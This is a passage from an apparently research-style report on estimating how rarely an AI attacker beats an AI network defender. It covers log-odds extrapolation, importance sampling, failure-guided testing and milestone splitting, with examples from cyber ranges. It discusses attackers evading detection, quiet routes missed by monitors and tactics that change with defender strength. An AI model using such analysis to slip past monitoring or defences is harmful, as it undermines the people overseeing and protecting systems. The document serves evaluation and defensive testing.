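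The slope may also differ between a weak defender and a strong one. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble data from the model's training. In its experiments, computation added more robustness to models that were already robust, and model size didn't explain the difference. If testers weaken a defender by substituting a less robust model, measure the benefit of each doubling of computation on it, and apply that slope to the full-strength model, they will probably underestimate the full-strength defender. Varying the computation of the full-strength model itself avoids this error.

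These studies measured how well single models resist manipulative inputs, not how well defenders protect a network over many hours. They support using computation as a handicap, but they give no reason to expect the same slope in another contest, or a linear relationship in any contest.

### One set of results, two curves

A straight line in log-odds assumes the logistic curve, which has a much fatter tail than the normal curve. At a lead of 1,000 Elo points, the logistic curve predicts an attacker win probability of 0.32% and the normal curve 0.02%.

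That comparison uses Elo's conventional scales. Testers who fit a curve to weakened defenders also fit its scale, which removes some of the disagreement but leaves plenty. Here are both curves fitted to the hypothetical results:

| Defender's computation | Actual wins in 100 | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| 2 | 22 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
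| 8 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 64 | not yet run | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Both curves fit every result to within one win, but against the full-strength defender the logistic curve predicts one attacker win in about 350 episodes and the normal curve one in about 2,000. The 95% range for the normal curve is about 0.003% to 0.6%. The earlier range of 0.07% to 1.2% was calculated assuming the logistic curve, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is right.

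The 300 direct episodes without an attacker win are too few to choose between the two predictions, since that result has an 86% chance under the normal curve and a 42% chance under the logistic curve. In 3,000 direct episodes, the attacker would be expected to win about nine times under the logistic curve and about once or twice under the normal curve, which would usually be enough to choose between them. Testers who can't run that many episodes should publish both predictions, and use the higher attacker win probability when underestimating the attacker would be the worse mistake.

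### Strengths that don't add up

Elo ratings are based on the assumption that log-odds add across opponents, so A's odds against C equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. Extrapolation relies on a similar assumption when testers measure the benefit of a stronger defender against one attacker and apply it to another, or add up the gaps between neighbouring defender levels.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that log-odds can fail to add even in a transitive game, where if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. In the paper's example, the best player beats each of the others only slightly more than half the time, while the second-best player beats the third almost every time. The Elo fit then ranks the second-best player first, because its high win rate against the weakest player outweighs its slight disadvantage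 against the best one.

Copies of the same player make this worse. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that Elo's prediction errors can grow quickly when a pool contains several agents that perform alike, and a set of weakened versions of one defender could be such a pool. Suppose A beats B and C 70% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, A averages 70% and B averages 62.5%, so Elo ranks A first. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to about 73% and leaves A's at 70%, so Elo now ranks B first even though A still beats B in 70% of their games.

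Testers can avoid this error by fitting one attacker's results directly against the defender's level, without a shared rating pool, but this still assumes that the levels differ only in strength. Bertrand and colleagues add a second number for each player, called consistency. In a transitive game, their model multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistencies to get the log-odds of a win. A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

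In the hypothetical example, suppose the full-strength defender is as strong as the line predicts but 20% more consistent than the weakened versions. The log-odds are then 20% further from zero, and the attacker wins 0.09% of episodes instead of 0.29%. If the defender is 20% less consistent, the attacker wins 0.92%. The attacker's win rate therefore varies about tenfold with the defender's consistency, which the straight line leaves out.

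Whether such refinements improve predictions depends on the amount of data. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings in a range of games and predicted their results from the rest. On average, their model had smaller errors than Elo, with the largest gains in games where strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the standard Elo assumptions on eight datasets of real contests and rejected them on every one. Yet Elo or one of its close relatives predicted results best on seven. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, with only 27 types of deck and about 4,600 games for each. Tang and colleagues explain that complex models need many games per player before their better fit outweighs the errors from estimating extra parameters.

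An attack–defence test has few players and many episodes per pairing, so it resembles the Hearthstone data more than chess, where thousands of players each play relatively few games. Elo's good results on the other seven datasets are also averages over all games, and in most of those games both players had a reasonable chance of winning. A model can do well on that average and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of rare wins.

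Even a measured gap between two players can change from one setting to another. A Stockfish developer's note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) reports that the engines goldfish and sungorus differed by 200 Elo points in the tournament used to calibrate Stockfish's strength settings, and by 300 on a public rating list. The opponents and playing conditions both differed, so the figures don't isolate the cause. According to Stockfish's FAQ, Elo differences generally depend on the conditions of the match. Testers therefore shouldn't apply a gap measured between two defender levels in one environment to another environment.

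Running a second attacker against the same weakened defenders directly tests whether strengths add up. If they do, the gap in log-odds between the two attackers is the same against every defender. Suppose the second attacker wins 60 of 100 episodes against the weakest defender, where the first won 40, a difference of 0.81 in log-odds. Against the defender with 8 units of computation, where the first attacker won 4, the second should then win about 8 or 9. If it wins 20, the value of extra computation depends on the attacker, and the second attacker needs its own line.

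### Attack routes that close

The attacker's wins against weak defenders may come from methods that would never work on the full-strength defender. For example, a weak defender may ignore a noisy scan of the whole network, while a strong one cuts the attacker off within minutes. The Aurora attacker in Zheng and Zhu's experiment collapsed in this way against the strongest defender, which could not have been predicted from its results against the weakest defender.

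The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose that the hypothetical attacker has two routes:

- A noisy route works less and less often as the defender gets more computation.
- A quiet route works in 1% of episodes at every level, because the defender never looks there.

The attacker's totals are still 40, 22, 10 and 4 wins, but about one win at each level comes from the quiet route. A line fitted to the noisy wins alone predicts an attacker win rate of about 0.16% at full strength. Adding the quiet route raises this to about 1.2%, four times the 0.29% predicted by a line fitted to all the wins. The tester couldn't detect the problem from the four totals, because the quiet route contributes only about one of the 40 wins at the weakest level and one of the four at the strongest level tested.

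Testers can look for such changes by recording how the attacker won each episode. If one route accounts for most wins at the weak levels but few at the strong ones, a single line fitted to all the wins combines two different trends. Fitting each route separately helps, although the rare routes will have wide intervals. Testers can also take attacks that beat weakened defenders and try them on the full-strength one. A route that fails every time shouldn't be used to predict future wins, but the failures don't prove that the route is closed, because the attacker may adapt it.

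An attacker that notices the defender is weak may stop hiding and take the fastest path, whereas it would spend hours avoiding detection by a strong defender. Its win rate against weakened defenders then reflects a tactic it wouldn't use against the full-strength one. Telling the attacker to expect a full-strength defender in every episode reduces this problem, as long as it can't easily tell when the defender is weakened.

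### Predicting a level before running it

All of these failures bend the line, so the best general test is to leave out the strongest of the weakened levels, predict its result from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual result. In the hypothetical example, the line through the levels with 1, 2 and 4 units of computation predicts a 4.5% attacker win probability at 8 units. The attacker won 4 of 100 episodes at that level, so the line passes the test.

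The test was easy to pass because, allowing for chance and uncertainty in the fit, anything from 1 to 12 wins would have been compatible with the prediction. The normal curve, which predicts 3.6%, also passes. With 1,000 episodes at each level, the logistic line would have passed only with about 30 to 66 wins in 1,000, a range narrow enough for the test to detect a substantial bend.

Zheng and Zhu's results allow a rough version of this test with real AI systems. Their attacker won 94 and 77 of 100 runs against the two weaker defenders. If the defender levels are equally spaced, a straight line in log-odds through those results predicts 42 wins against the strongest defender, and the attacker won 52. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% range for the predicted win rate is about 17% to 71%. But nobody has established that the levels are equally spaced, and these win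 rates are too high to test whether the extrapolation holds when the attacker almost never wins.

The chess results show how well the test works with enough data. Critter's first two doublings added 108 and 111 points, so a tester would have predicted about 110 for the next. The actual gain was 188, and the difference is far larger than the measurement error of about 10 points. The test would also have detected the later decline, because gains of 404 and 356 points were followed by one of 302. A tester with 100 episodes per level would have missed that decline, since the standard error of such a prediction is about 78 points in the hypothetical example.

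Predicting three doublings ahead is much harder than predicting one, so a line that passes a one-doubling test may still fail at full strength. With enough levels, testers can fit the line without the strongest three and use it to predict the strongest, which is as far ahead as the real extrapolation. They should choose the levels, the curve and the passing range before seeing the held-out results, or they may keep adjusting the fit until it passes.

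If the prediction fails, testers can add levels closer to full strength and fit only those, provided the attacker still wins often enough there. If it doesn't, they should discard the fitted line and report the limit from the direct episodes alone, which is about 1% for the 300 winless episodes in the example.

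## Reweighting wins against weakened defenders

Testers can also use wins against a weakened defender without fitting a curve across several levels of weakness. They weight each win by how likely the full-strength defender would be to act the same way, relative to the weakened one. This is a form of importance sampling, a method that draws samples from a source where the event is common and weights each one to correct for the change of source.

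In a hypothetical contest, the attacker can win only if the defender ignores an alarm. The full-strength defender ignores it 1% of the time, and the attacker wins 30% of those episodes, so its overall win probability is 0.3%. The testers build a weakened defender that ignores the alarm 50% of the time, and the attacker wins about 150 of 1,000 episodes against it. The weakened defender is 50 times as likely to ignore the alarm, so each win against it counts as 1/50. The reweighted wins add up to about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, which matches the attacker's win probability against the full-strength defender.

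A direct test of 1,000 episodes would also produce about three wins, but the standard error of the lead would be about 100 Elo points. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 13 points because it is based on 150 wins. A direct test would need about 59,000 episodes to reach the same precision.

### The weight of a whole episode

A real episode contains many decisions. Its probability is a product of terms for everything that happened:

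P(episode) = environment terms × attacker terms × defender terms

Each term is the probability of one event given what came before, such as the network's response to a command or the defender's next action. Replacing the full-strength defender with a weakened one changes only the defender terms. When testers divide the episode's probability under one defender by its probability under the other, the environment and attacker terms cancel:

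weight = [ full(b₁) / weak(b₁) ] × [ full(b₂) / weak(b₂) ] × … × [ full(b_T) / weak(b_T) ]

Here b₁ to b_T are the actions that the weakened defender took, and full(b) and weak(b) are the probabilities that the full and weakened defenders would take action b after the same history. The estimated attacker win probability is the sum of the weights of all attacker wins, divided by the total number of episodes. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the same product for single-agent settings, where researchers use one agent's record to evaluate another.

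Because the attacker's terms cancel, testers don't need to know its action probabilities, so the attacker can be a closed commercial model. But the attacker and the environment must respond the same way to the same history, whichever defender is present. A defender that thinks less and so acts sooner violates this condition, unless the testers give both versions the same delay.

Testers need the probability that the defender assigns to each of its actions. A language model's action is a piece of text, and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the fragments that the model produces one at a time. The product also includes the tokens of any reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Testers therefore need access to the model itself, or to an interface that reports token probabilities for text they supply.

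The weakened defender must also have some chance of producing every episode that the full-strength defender could lose. Removing a tool can violate this condition. If the attacker sometimes wins by exploiting how the full-strength defender uses that tool, those wins can't occur against the weakened defender, so reweighting its episodes can't account for them.

Reweighting is almost as unreliable when the weakened defender has a very small chance of taking an action as when it has none. Suppose the full-strength defender in the alarm example also restarts a server in 10% of episodes, and the attacker wins 2% of those. The attacker's true win probability is then 0.5%. If the weakened defender restarts the server only once in 10,000 episodes, 499 out of 500 tests of 1,000 episodes will contain no such win and will give an estimate of about 0.3%, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the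 remaining test, one win has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimate above 100%. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but a tester runs only one and will usually get an estimate that is too low.

Testers can cap the weight at 10 by running a tenth of the episodes with the full-strength defender and treating the whole set as one mixture. The weight becomes full / (0.9 × weak + 0.1 × full), where each term is now the probability of the defender's whole sequence of actions. In the worst case, the method then needs about ten times as many episodes as direct testing. The restart wins would still be uncommon, and about four tests in five would miss them.

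### Why long episodes defeat the weights

The average weight over all of the weakened defender's episodes is 1, but the weights may be very uneven. A standard measure of this is the second moment, which is the average of the squared weights. Dividing the number of episodes by the second moment gives a rough effective sample size. If every defender action multiplies the second moment by 1.05, it grows like compound interest:

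| Weakened decisions per episode | Second moment of the weight | Effective size of a 1,000-episode sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 784 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 377 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 87 |
| 200 | about 17,000 | 0.06 |

A small handicap is enough to reach a factor of 1.05, such as raising the chance of missing an alert from 1% to 6.5%. Over 200 alerts, the weakened defender then misses 13 on average, while the full-strength one misses 2. An episode with 13 misses has a weight of about one millionth, compared with about 1,950 for an episode with 2 misses. Only about one in 7,200 episodes against the weakened defender has 2 misses, so nearly all of the testing goes into episodes that contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

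Researchers who evaluate decision-making agents have known about this problem for years. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the problem and explains that the variances of individual steps multiply. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of episodes needed can grow as 2 to the power of the episode length. The same growth can occur in a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes.

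For rare attacker wins, the spread of weights among the winning episodes matters most. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of a reweighted estimate into two parts. In the terms used here, their formula is:

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

Here, r is the share of weakened episodes that the attacker wins, and χ² is the variance of the winning episodes' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the original alarm example, r is 0.15 and every win has the same weight, so χ² is zero and the relative standard error is 7.5%. If χ² were above about 49, the weakened defender would give a less precise estimate than the full-strength one, despite losing 50 times as often. A good handicap therefore makes every way the full-strength defender can lose more common by about the same factor.

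### Shortening the product

At any decision where the weakened defender acts exactly as the full-strength one would, the ratio is 1 and drops out of the product. Testers can therefore use a much harsher handicap if they weaken the defender at only a few decisions, for example 5 out of 200. Raising the chance of a missed alert from 1% to 35% multiplies the second moment by 1.5 at each weakened decision, so five of them bring it to only about 7.6.

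Testers can use information the defender lacks to choose when to weaken it. For example, they might weaken it only when they can see from the logs that the attacker is about to use a stolen password. This is legitimate as long as they record the probabilities that actually applied and the attacker can't see the choice. If the real losses come from other decisions, the estimate stays unbiased, but the weakening doesn't make those losses more common.

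Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this idea to automated cars in simulated highway traffic. Most surrounding vehicles drove as human drivers do in recorded data. At critical moments, the simulator made one of them more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre, and the researchers reweighted the resulting accidents. They note that importance sampling becomes exponentially less efficient as more variables are altered, and prove that altering only a small critical set avoids this. Such a set exists in driving because most crashes involve few vehicles over a short time. The method cut the driving needed for the same accuracy by several orders of magnitude.

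The car under test drove normally throughout, and only its surroundings changed. The equivalent in an attack–defence test is to keep the defender at full strength and make dangerous attacker actions more common, which requires the attacker's action probabilities instead of the defender's. It is an open question whether a few moments also decide the outcome of intrusions. They do when a defender loses by missing one login, but not when it loses by being slightly slow all day.

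Changing the formula is a less reliable remedy. One alternative weights each reward by only the decisions that came before it, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this doesn't always reduce the variance in episodes of limited length. It can't help when the only reward is for a win at the end, because every decision comes before that reward. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids weakened versions altogether by sampling only from the original model and making extra copies of promising partial runs.

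### Less safe models as a source of samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration with language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, an ICML paper. To estimate how often a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a particular query, they sampled from deliberately less safe versions of the model. They tested five open models, with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 313 harmful queries.

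Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but with 10,000 random samples per query, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The researchers then drew samples from the less safe versions, had an automated judge mark the harmful ones, and reweighted them. The results agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

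The agreement is less certain at a rate of 1 in 10,000 than at higher rates, because the brute-force run contains only about one harmful answer. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.0003% to 0.056%. The plotted comparison also leaves out queries for which the brute-force run produced no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their references are noisy for the rarest cases, that the judge makes mistakes, and that the method needs access to the model's weights.

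These are single responses to fixed queries, not contests between agents. The paper also gives a formula for conversations of several turns, in which the weight contains only the ratios for the model under test because the simulated user's terms cancel. The same cancellation occurs in a two-player episode, but the researchers did not test the formula because they had limited computing power.

Yang and colleagues applied the approach to much rarer events, estimating the probabilities of more than 300 of them in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most were the appearance of a particular token in a short output, because the researchers could calculate accurate reference values for these. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation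 used to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value. That is impressive for such rare events, but it is an error of up to 480 points on the Elo scale. The paper is motivated by the risk from autonomous agents, but its longest outputs were 50 tokens, whereas a defender might write thousands in one episode.

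### Learning from weaker agents where to test the strong one

Testers can also use weaker agents to find where the strong agent is likely to fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed this approach at DeepMind in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* and tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell.

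The method has four steps:

1. Record the starting conditions and results of episodes during training, when the agent is weaker and fails more often.
2. Train a predictor on these records to estimate the chance of failure from each starting condition.
3. Draw starting conditions at random, and keep each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure.
4. Run the final agent from the conditions that remain, and divide each failure by the probability of keeping its starting condition. Average the results over the episodes run, then multiply by the average probability of keeping a condition.

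The square root comes from minimising the variance when the same starting condition can lead to either success or failure. The method tests a condition with a predicted 1% failure rate ten times as often as one with a predicted 0.01% rate, relative to how often each occurs naturally. The weight is a single ratio, however long the episode, because the final agent plays at full strength throughout.

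| Task | Goal | Direct episodes | Guided episodes | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving | Estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate, or about 190 Elo points either way, 95% of the time. The method saves far fewer episodes when estimating the rate than when finding a failure, because one dangerous starting condition is enough to find a failure, while the estimate has to cover all of them. The episode counts exclude training the predictor. With training included, the researchers found failures 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster with the humanoid.

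In an attack–defence test, the starting conditions could be network layouts, software versions or the attacker's first foothold. The testers would use weakened defenders to learn which conditions lead to attacker wins, then run the full-strength defender mostly on those. This can't help if every episode starts the same way and only the models' random choices differ.

The approach relies on the strong agent failing where weaker ones failed. If it fails somewhere new, the estimate is still unbiased as long as every starting condition has some chance of selection, but it will usually be too low. Suppose a predictor flags 1% of networks as risky, predicting a 4% attacker win rate on those and 0.0004% on the rest. The attacker actually wins 5% of episodes on the flagged networks and 0.05% on the others, or about 0.1% overall. Out of 1,000 guided episodes, about half are on flagged networks and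 produce about 25 attacker wins. The other half have only a 22% chance of producing any. The estimated attacker win rate is therefore usually about 0.05%, which overstates the defender's lead by about 120 points.

Uesato and colleagues saw a related failure when, as a comparison, they reran their final agents from the exact conditions that had caused failures in training. One humanoid agent passed all of them, although it still failed from other poses. They argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which protects against missed failures. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that assigns higher risk to unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running direct tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the direct estimate if those tests find several failures. An AI attacker makes the problem harder than it was in their experiments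 because, unlike a race track, it can look for new weaknesses in the strong defender.

Feng and colleagues later applied the same idea in their driving work, using stand-in models of the car to learn which manoeuvres would be dangerous. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a way to improve this learning by cutting the uncritical moments out of recorded drives and joining the critical ones together. None of these studies reweights a contest between two language-model agents.

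### Checking a reweighted estimate

A small spread in the observed weights doesn't prove that an estimate is sound. Yang and colleagues warn that the spread can be small even when the sample has missed whole routes to the event, because the missing routes are the ones with large weights.

Testers can check the reweighting by averaging the weights of all episodes, including those the attacker lost. The average should be close to 1. In the server-restart example, most tests of 1,000 episodes contain no restart, so the average is about 0.90, with a standard error of 0.03. This shortfall indicates that the weakened defender has left out something the full-strength one does fairly often. The check wouldn't detect a missing action that the full-strength defender takes only once in 1,000 episodes, even if the attacker won every time.

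Episodes against the full-strength defender provide a separate check on the reweighted estimate. If the estimate is 0.01% and the attacker wins three of 1,000 such episodes, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, since a correct estimate would give that result by chance only about once in 6,500 tests. If the attacker wins none, the result is compatible with the estimate but also with any win probability up to about 0.3%. Testers can get more evidence by weakening the defender in a second, quite different way and reweighting those wins too. If the two estimates disagree by more than their errors allow, the wins against at least one of the weakened defenders leave out some of the ways the full-strength defender loses.

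## Using partial progress in multi-stage attacks

An attacker that almost never wins may still get a long way into the network. In a hypothetical test, stealing a file takes four milestones: the attacker has to obtain a working login, reach an internal server, gain administrator rights there and copy the file out. A record of wins and losses treats an attacker that fails at the last milestone the same as one that fails at the first. Testers can use that lost information by measuring each milestone separately and multiplying the results:

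P(attacker wins) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × P(M₄ | M₃)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the attacker passes the second milestone when it starts with the first already behind it. Suppose the testers prepare a starting state for each milestone and run the attacker 100 times from each:

| Milestone | Passes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Obtain a login | 30 |
| Reach the server | 25 |
| Gain administrator rights | 20 |
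| Copy the file out | 20 |

The product is 0.3%, which puts the defender about 1,009 Elo points ahead, with a 95% range of roughly 125 points either way. Testers would need about 2,500 complete episodes for the same precision, and each would take longer than a run at one milestone.

In multilevel splitting, the original form of the method, the starting states come from the attacker's own runs. Whenever a run passes a milestone, the testers save the state and start new runs from copies of it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 paper on particles passing through a barrier. Alternatively, a person can complete the earlier milestones and hand the resulting state to the attacker.

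### Ten runs per milestone

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the method to language-model agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They ran each task from start to finish. If the agent never succeeded, they started it from human-prepared states at each milestone and multiplied the success rates.

One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues started from a uniform prior for each milestone and calculated a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one trial. With a uniform prior on the whole task instead, reaching the same bound would take about 10,000 complete runs, all of them failures. Forty short runs, ten per milestone, can replace these only if multiplying the four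 milestone probabilities is valid.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that milestones make the estimate less noisy. Their longer post, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, gives the example of a task with two milestones that an agent passes 1 time in 20 each, so it completes the task 1 time in 400. In 100 complete runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. Running each milestone 100 times instead requires about the same total resources and makes the variance of the estimate 9.5 times lower. Extra milestones soon stop helping, and eight are nearly as good as sixteen.

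The team then tested the milestone estimates on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. The estimates agreed with the measured rate on nine tasks when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on seven tasks.

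Phuong and colleagues also used a fallback method for milestones that the agent never passed. At each step, a human expert read the agent's possible next actions from most to least probable and chose the first one that looked useful. Choosing the i-th action multiplied the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)). As Højmark and colleagues point out, this is a reweighted estimate with the wrong weights, because even choosing the most probable action halves the estimate. An agent that needed no help over 20 easy steps would get a success probability of about one in a million. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, these estimates correlated only weakly with the actual success rates.

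### Where the product goes wrong

The milestone estimates were low mostly because agents succeeded by routes that the milestones didn't cover. One task was written for a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. In another, an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess a later answer correctly 1 time in 12. Phuong and colleagues' own tasks included steps that an agent could take in a different order. A network attacker has at least as much freedom. If it can persuade an employee to send the file, it doesn't need access to the server or administrator rights, and no run started from a prepared state will show this. The milestone method suits tasks with only one practical order, such as downloading wallet software, creating a Bitcoin wallet and then generating an address.

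Prepared states can also be better or worse than the ones an attacker reaches by itself. On one of the ten tasks, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality work. Restarting from those seven gave too low an estimate. Restarting the second milestone from a clean human solution gave an estimate of 4.3% when the true rate was 1%, an error of about 260 Elo points.

An AI defender adds a difficulty that these tasks didn't have, because it also carries state from earlier stages. An attacker that has reached the server has probably set off some alerts, and the defender may already be searching for it. If testers place the attacker on the server and start the defender fresh, they measure success against a defender that has no record of the attack so far. To restart the episode faithfully, testers have to restore the logs, the defender's memory and its unfinished work as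 well as the attacker's position.

Success at different milestones may also share a cause. Suppose that half of the test networks are badly configured, and the attacker passes each milestone 90% of the time on those networks and 10% on the rest. Its average pass rate is 50% at each milestone, so multiplying the averages for four milestones gives a win probability of 6.3%. The true win probability is about 33%, because the same networks are easy at every stage. The product therefore overstates the defender's lead by about 350 points. Splitting from saved states avoids this error, because most runs that pass the first milestone come from the badly configured networks, and their copies stay on those networks.

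The product of the stage success rates can instead overestimate an agent's chance of completing the attack if the agent handles single stages well but can't connect them. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security testing company Irregular, is based on the observation that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own mistakes. Testers can check for all of these errors by running some complete episodes against a weakened defender, where the attacker wins often enough for its win rate to be compared with the product.

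### Small gains per step, large gains per attack

Long attacks can make the gap between the two sides look almost unbridgeable when it isn't. If an attack has k independent steps and the attacker completes each with probability p, it completes the whole attack with probability p^k. For 32 steps:

| Success per step | Success of the whole attack | Odds per step, in Elo points | Defender's lead over the whole attack |
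|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 241 | 1,240 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 382 | 580 |
| 95% | 19% | 512 | 248 |
| 98% | 52% | 676 | −17 |

Going from 80% to 95% per step is a gain of about 270 points at each step, but it removes about 1,000 points of the defender's lead over the whole attack. The exchange rate between the two is:

whole-attack points per point gained at every step = k(1 − p) / (1 − p^k)

When an attacker has an 80% chance of success at each step, each point it gains per step adds 6.4 points over the whole attack. At 95%, each point adds about 2, and this figure approaches 1 as the chance of success per step approaches 100%. An attacker therefore gains fastest in the range where it almost never wins and testers can barely see it improving.

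The table also shows how a mediocre defender can win almost every episode. A defender that stops each step only one time in five still defeats 99.92% of attacks, because it has 32 chances to stop each attack. If the attacker learns to avoid most of those interceptions, the defender's win rate drops quickly.

A smaller gain per step is enough only if the difficulty is spread evenly across the steps. If the attacker finds 31 steps trivial and completes the other 0.08% of the time, its overall win probability is the same, but it has to gain the full 1,000 points on that one step to reach 19%. Testers can tell these two cases apart only if they record where each attack stopped, as well as whether it won or lost.

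The gain per step also depends on how finely the testers divide the attack. With nine equally difficult milestones instead of 32 steps, the same overall improvement takes about 313 points per milestone. A per-step gap therefore means little unless the testers define a step.

### The 32-step range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" that requires an attack of exactly this length. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of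 Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

If every step were a single try with the same success probability, an average of 16 steps would imply about 95.3% per step and 22 steps about 97.6%, a difference of only about 120 Elo points per step. Under the same assumption, we would expect Opus 4.6 to finish 22% of its runs and the earlier Mythos Preview 46%. Both finished fewer, which could mean some late steps are especially hard, but with ten runs each the shortfalls could also be chance.

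The equal-step model is only a rough guide, because agents could keep working after a failed attempt, up to a limit of 100 million tokens. Some steps also seem much harder than others. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that step counts alone don't show whether a model stalls because it can't do a particular step or because it can't sustain a long operation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, and restarting runs from these would be a natural way to test which explanation is right.

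None of these attackers faced an active defender. AISI gave the models initial access to a network with no defensive tools, and the models weren't penalised for actions that would set off alerts. AISI said in May that it was developing ranges with active defences, but in July its ranges still had none. The results therefore can't be used to estimate a defender's lead. They show how quickly completed attacks can appear once the success rate per step is high, but a defender would change more than that rate. An alert at step 5 could make every later step harder, so the steps would no longer be independent.

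Tests of separate skills suggest which steps might hold attackers back when a defender is monitoring them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of vulnerability discovery and exploitation challenges, up from 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. If an attack has to evade detection five times and those rates carry over, the newer model would succeed all five times in about 4% of attacks, however good its other skills are. Irregular also found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

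### What a failed attempt erases

So far the attacker has had one pass through the milestones. A real attacker can try again, and its chances then depend on how much progress survives a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked this out in October 2026. In their model, a campaign consists of B attempts, where one attempt is a single try at a single milestone. Suppose each of k milestones has the same small success probability p:

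- **Full reset:** every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. It needs k successes in a row, and there are about B places where such a run could start, so its chance of completing the attack is about B p^k.
- **Progress kept:** a failure costs only the attempt. The attacker needs any k successes among its B attempts, so its chance is about (Bp)^k / k!.

Both approximations hold when B is large and completion is still rare, but the formula for kept progress also requires a small Bp. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under full reset and multiplies it by 16 under kept progress.

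Checkpoints are an intermediate case, in which a failure erases only the progress made since the last checkpoint. If an attack has four milestones and a checkpoint after the second, the risk is about B²p⁴/2.

The distinction decides how much reassurance testers can take from a record without a single pass. Take the "Implement paper" result again, with ten failures at each of four milestones, and ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the calculation for a full reset runs as follows:

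1. The 40 failures are compatible with any set of success probabilities that would produce them at least 1 time in 40.
2. Within that set, the product of the four probabilities is largest when they are all equal, at 1 − 40^(−1/40), or about 8.8%.
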